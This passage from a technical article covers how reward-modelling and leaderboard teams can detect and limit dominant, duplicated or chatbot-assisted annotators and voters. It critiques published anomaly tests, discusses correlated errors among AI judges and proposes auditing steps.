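If the second model has won 20% of many earlier votes, a new vote for it gives a $p$ of about 0.2. The test adds up $-2\ln p$ over a voter's first $j$ votes and flags the voter if the total is higher than chance would plausibly produce. It checks at five random points within the first 100 votes, so a manipulator cannot plan around a known schedule.

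To validate the test, Chiang and colleagues hand-picked 25 anomalous users, whose prompts were meaningless or highly repetitive, such as "hi" a hundred times, and compared them with 25 normal users who had each cast at least 50 votes. At a significance level of 0.1, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. The 12 anomalous users it missed were mostly people who behaved oddly only some of the time. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but this is close to the fraction of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14).

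The false alarms could be a bigger problem on a real site. If 1% of 10,000 voters are anomalous and the same error rates apply, the test will catch 52 of them and also flag about 400 normal voters. This estimate is very rough, since the false alarm rate is based on one person.

The published formula also cannot detect bias between evenly matched models. For such a pair, $p$ is about 0.5 for one choice and 1 for the other, so a vote adds at most 1.4 to the total. The threshold is always higher than 2 per vote, so the test would never flag someone who voted only on such pairs, however one-sided their choices. It mainly flags people who keep voting for clear underdogs, and only when the underdog is listed second. The previous section showed that the leading models are nearly tied, so one voter's consistent taste could change their ranking.

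SciArena, a leaderboard for answers to scientific questions, uses the same test for votes from the public. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*SciArena*, 2025) also reviewed a sample of 133 of these votes by hand and judged 12 (9%) to be wrong and another 23 to be debatable. The review is evidence about the votes, but it does not show whether the test removed the right people.

3D Arena, which ranks models that turn images into three-dimensional objects, requires voters to log in and tests how often each one agrees with the consensus. Ebert (2025) reports in *3D Arena* that the test flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts at a threshold of p < 0.00001. Chance alone would produce about 0.1 such accounts, so nearly all of the 31 probably do vote differently from the majority, but this doesn't show that they are fraudulent. Ebert notes that professional 3D work requires objects with a clean internal structure,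 while voters mostly reward visual appeal, so the 31 might include a professional who always voted for clean structure.

Ebert describes the result as 99.75% "user authenticity", although flagging 31 of 8,096 accounts would leave 99.6%. Both figures are the share of accounts that the test did not flag, and many of those accounts had cast too few votes for the test to work. If people typically agree with the consensus 70% of the time, a user has to disagree ten times in a row to reach the threshold, and the median user had cast eight votes.

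Like the Dawid-Skene method, such comparisons work badly when one person dominates the consensus. In the running example, the long answer is the majority choice, so the heavy annotator always agrees with the majority and the other 70 disagree with it half the time. A test that counts disagreements would flag those 70 instead of the heavy annotator. The team can avoid this by comparing each annotator with a consensus that leaves out their own labels and gives everyone else one vote.

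### When accounts and people do not match

All of these checks count accounts or codes, which may not correspond to people. Suppose the heavy annotator splits the 3,000 labels evenly among 30 accounts. The aggregate is just as distorted as before, but the largest share falls from 30% to 1%, and the effective number of sources rises from 10 to 100. Removing any one of the 30 accounts now changes the long answer's win rate by only 0.35 points, and the clustered standard error falls from 10.6 points to 2.3.

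A company that pays its annotators can use payment details, devices and working hours to link accounts, information that the traders who faced Théo's four accounts on Polymarket didn't have. It can also look for pairs of accounts that agree far more often than other pairs do. When it finds accounts that probably come from the same source, it should give them one code and repeat the calculations.

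Many people can share one network address, so a site that caps votes by address may block hundreds of honest voters, while someone with two addresses gets twice the limit. A site can calculate its results once by address and once by browser or login. If the two rankings match, uncertainty about who cast which votes does not matter much.

*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a leaderboard for AI agents that counts only one vote per person on each comparison. If someone votes twice under different identities, the site keeps the earliest vote. This works only once the site has recognised that both identities belong to the same person.

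### When annotators use the same chatbot

Different people can also act as one source. If 20 annotators copy their answers from the same chatbot, the payment records will list 20 people, but their labels will mostly reflect one model's preferences.

Surveys provide the best recent evidence of how common chatbot use is among paid participants. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of responses on the recruitment site Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rate above 98% on their site, so a good record with previous employers offered little protection. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot, or distinguish people who generated their answers with one from people who only polished them.

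Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked a language model to identify AI-written answers in seven surveys, some from before ChatGPT's release and some from after. It flagged 30.6% of answers in the later surveys and 6.2% in the 2021 surveys, where nearly all the flags must have been false alarms. Two newer models flagged over 40% of the 2021 answers, too many to be useful. The researchers also generated chatbot answers in advance and looked for close matches. At the strictest setting, this method flagged 0.2% of the earlier answers and 2.1% of the later ones, so it raised few false alarms but probably missed most chatbot use.

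Both studies concern written answers. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better submits only a click, and neither study shows how often that happens. A team could record when annotators copy text out of the task, or ask popular chatbots to label the same comparisons and look for annotators who match one of them unusually closely. The second check adapts the answer-matching method for use on choices between two responses. It is untested, and it would also flag annotators who agree with the chatbot because it is right.

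Suppose 21 of the 70 ordinary annotators copy their labels from one chatbot. The chatbot then supplies 21% of the dataset, and the effective number of sources falls from 10.3 to 7.2. If the team removes the heavy annotator, the chatbot's share of the remaining 7,000 labels rises to 30%, making it as dominant as the heavy annotator was.

It would not help much if the annotators used different chatbots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions that 100 people had each answered. The models often made the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\phi$ between their errors, their votes are worth

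$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\phi}$$

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of the questions in the main test, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and combining them with the Dawid-Skene method. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the weights used the correct answers. So if annotators share a source of error, better weights will probably not fix the dataset, and the team needs people who work differently.

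The same formula applies to annotators who don't use chatbots. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that annotators are often clustered by vendor, region, working conditions and the material they have seen. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of 0.2, even thousands of annotators count as no more than five independent ones. A team can estimate the correlation from items with known answers that several annotators labelled.

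### A sequence for a reward-modelling team

A team that trains reward models could combine these checks as follows.

1. Calculate shares and the effective number of sources after all filtering, overall and within each language and topic. Give accounts that probably belong to one person a single code. The calculation is simple arithmetic, but the studies above did not test how reliably a team can link accounts.

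2. Remove each source in turn and recalculate simple figures, such as how often the long answer wins. Then retrain the reward model without each of the largest sources, and several times without the same number of random labels. Summed influence scores can help choose which other sources to test. Experiments support influence scores for single labels, but nobody seems to have tested adding them up by annotator, or retraining without one honest annotator.

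3. Inspect any source whose removal changes the model far more than random removals do. The source may have labelled different material, so other annotators should relabel about 100 of its comparisons. In the running example they would choose the long answer about 50 times, with a standard error of 5, while the heavy annotator chose it 100 times. SciArena's researchers agreed with a second expert on 82% of comparisons and with their own earlier choices on 94%, so some disagreement is normal even among careful people. Relabelling is a tested way to judge the quality of votes, but its use on dominant sources is an inference.

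4. Choose a remedy that fits the cause. If one person used several accounts, count them as one. If the source is careful but has unusual tastes, cap or reweight its labels. If the source is the only one on a topic, keep its labels and collect more from other people. If its answers to questions of fact are often wrong, discard them. The effect of a cap on an average follows from arithmetic, but its effect on a reward model trained by a real annotation team is unmeasured.

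5. Repeat the removal test on the new dataset, since removing one dominant source can create another.

The team should decide before step 2 how large a change will trigger an inspection. Otherwise it could end up inspecting only annotators whose preferences it dislikes. A reasonable starting point is three times the typical change from random removals, which in the running example is about 1 point for a source with 3,000 labels. This threshold is a judgment and doesn't come from research.

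### A sequence for an evaluation team

Leaderboard operators can follow the same order with much less computation, because they refit a ranking instead of retraining a model. They should first count the voters behind each model's score and behind each category, then set a minimum effective number of voters as well as a minimum number of votes. A score based on 1,000 votes mostly reflects one person's preferences if that person cast 600 of them.

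Next, the site should calculate its error bars by treating each voter's votes as a cluster. CoArena's design does this and publishes no error bars unless the voters outnumber the models. In one of its examples, five systems receive 211 votes. The leaderboard shows error bars if 211 people cast those votes, but not if three people did. The rule is sensible, although all the numbers in the paper are illustrative rather than data from real voters.

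The site should then refit the ranking without its most active 1% of voters, and without each model's most frequent voters one at a time. If a model's rank moves outside its published range, staff should look at the votes responsible. They can use a test like Arena's to choose whom to inspect, but that test was validated on only 50 users, so a flag alone doesn't justify deleting someone's votes.

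Kovuru and Jannu propose a milder response. Their leaderboard excludes votes from people marked as untrusted and votes cast faster than anyone could read the answers. It gives everyone else a trust weight between 0.1 and 1, so doubtful voters still have some influence. It also publishes the total number of exclusions beside the rating. No published test shows whether such weights improve a ranking, and an honest voter with unusual tastes might receive a low weight.

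If one voter still dominates a model's score or a category, the site can cap that person's votes on it or show the model to more people before ranking it.
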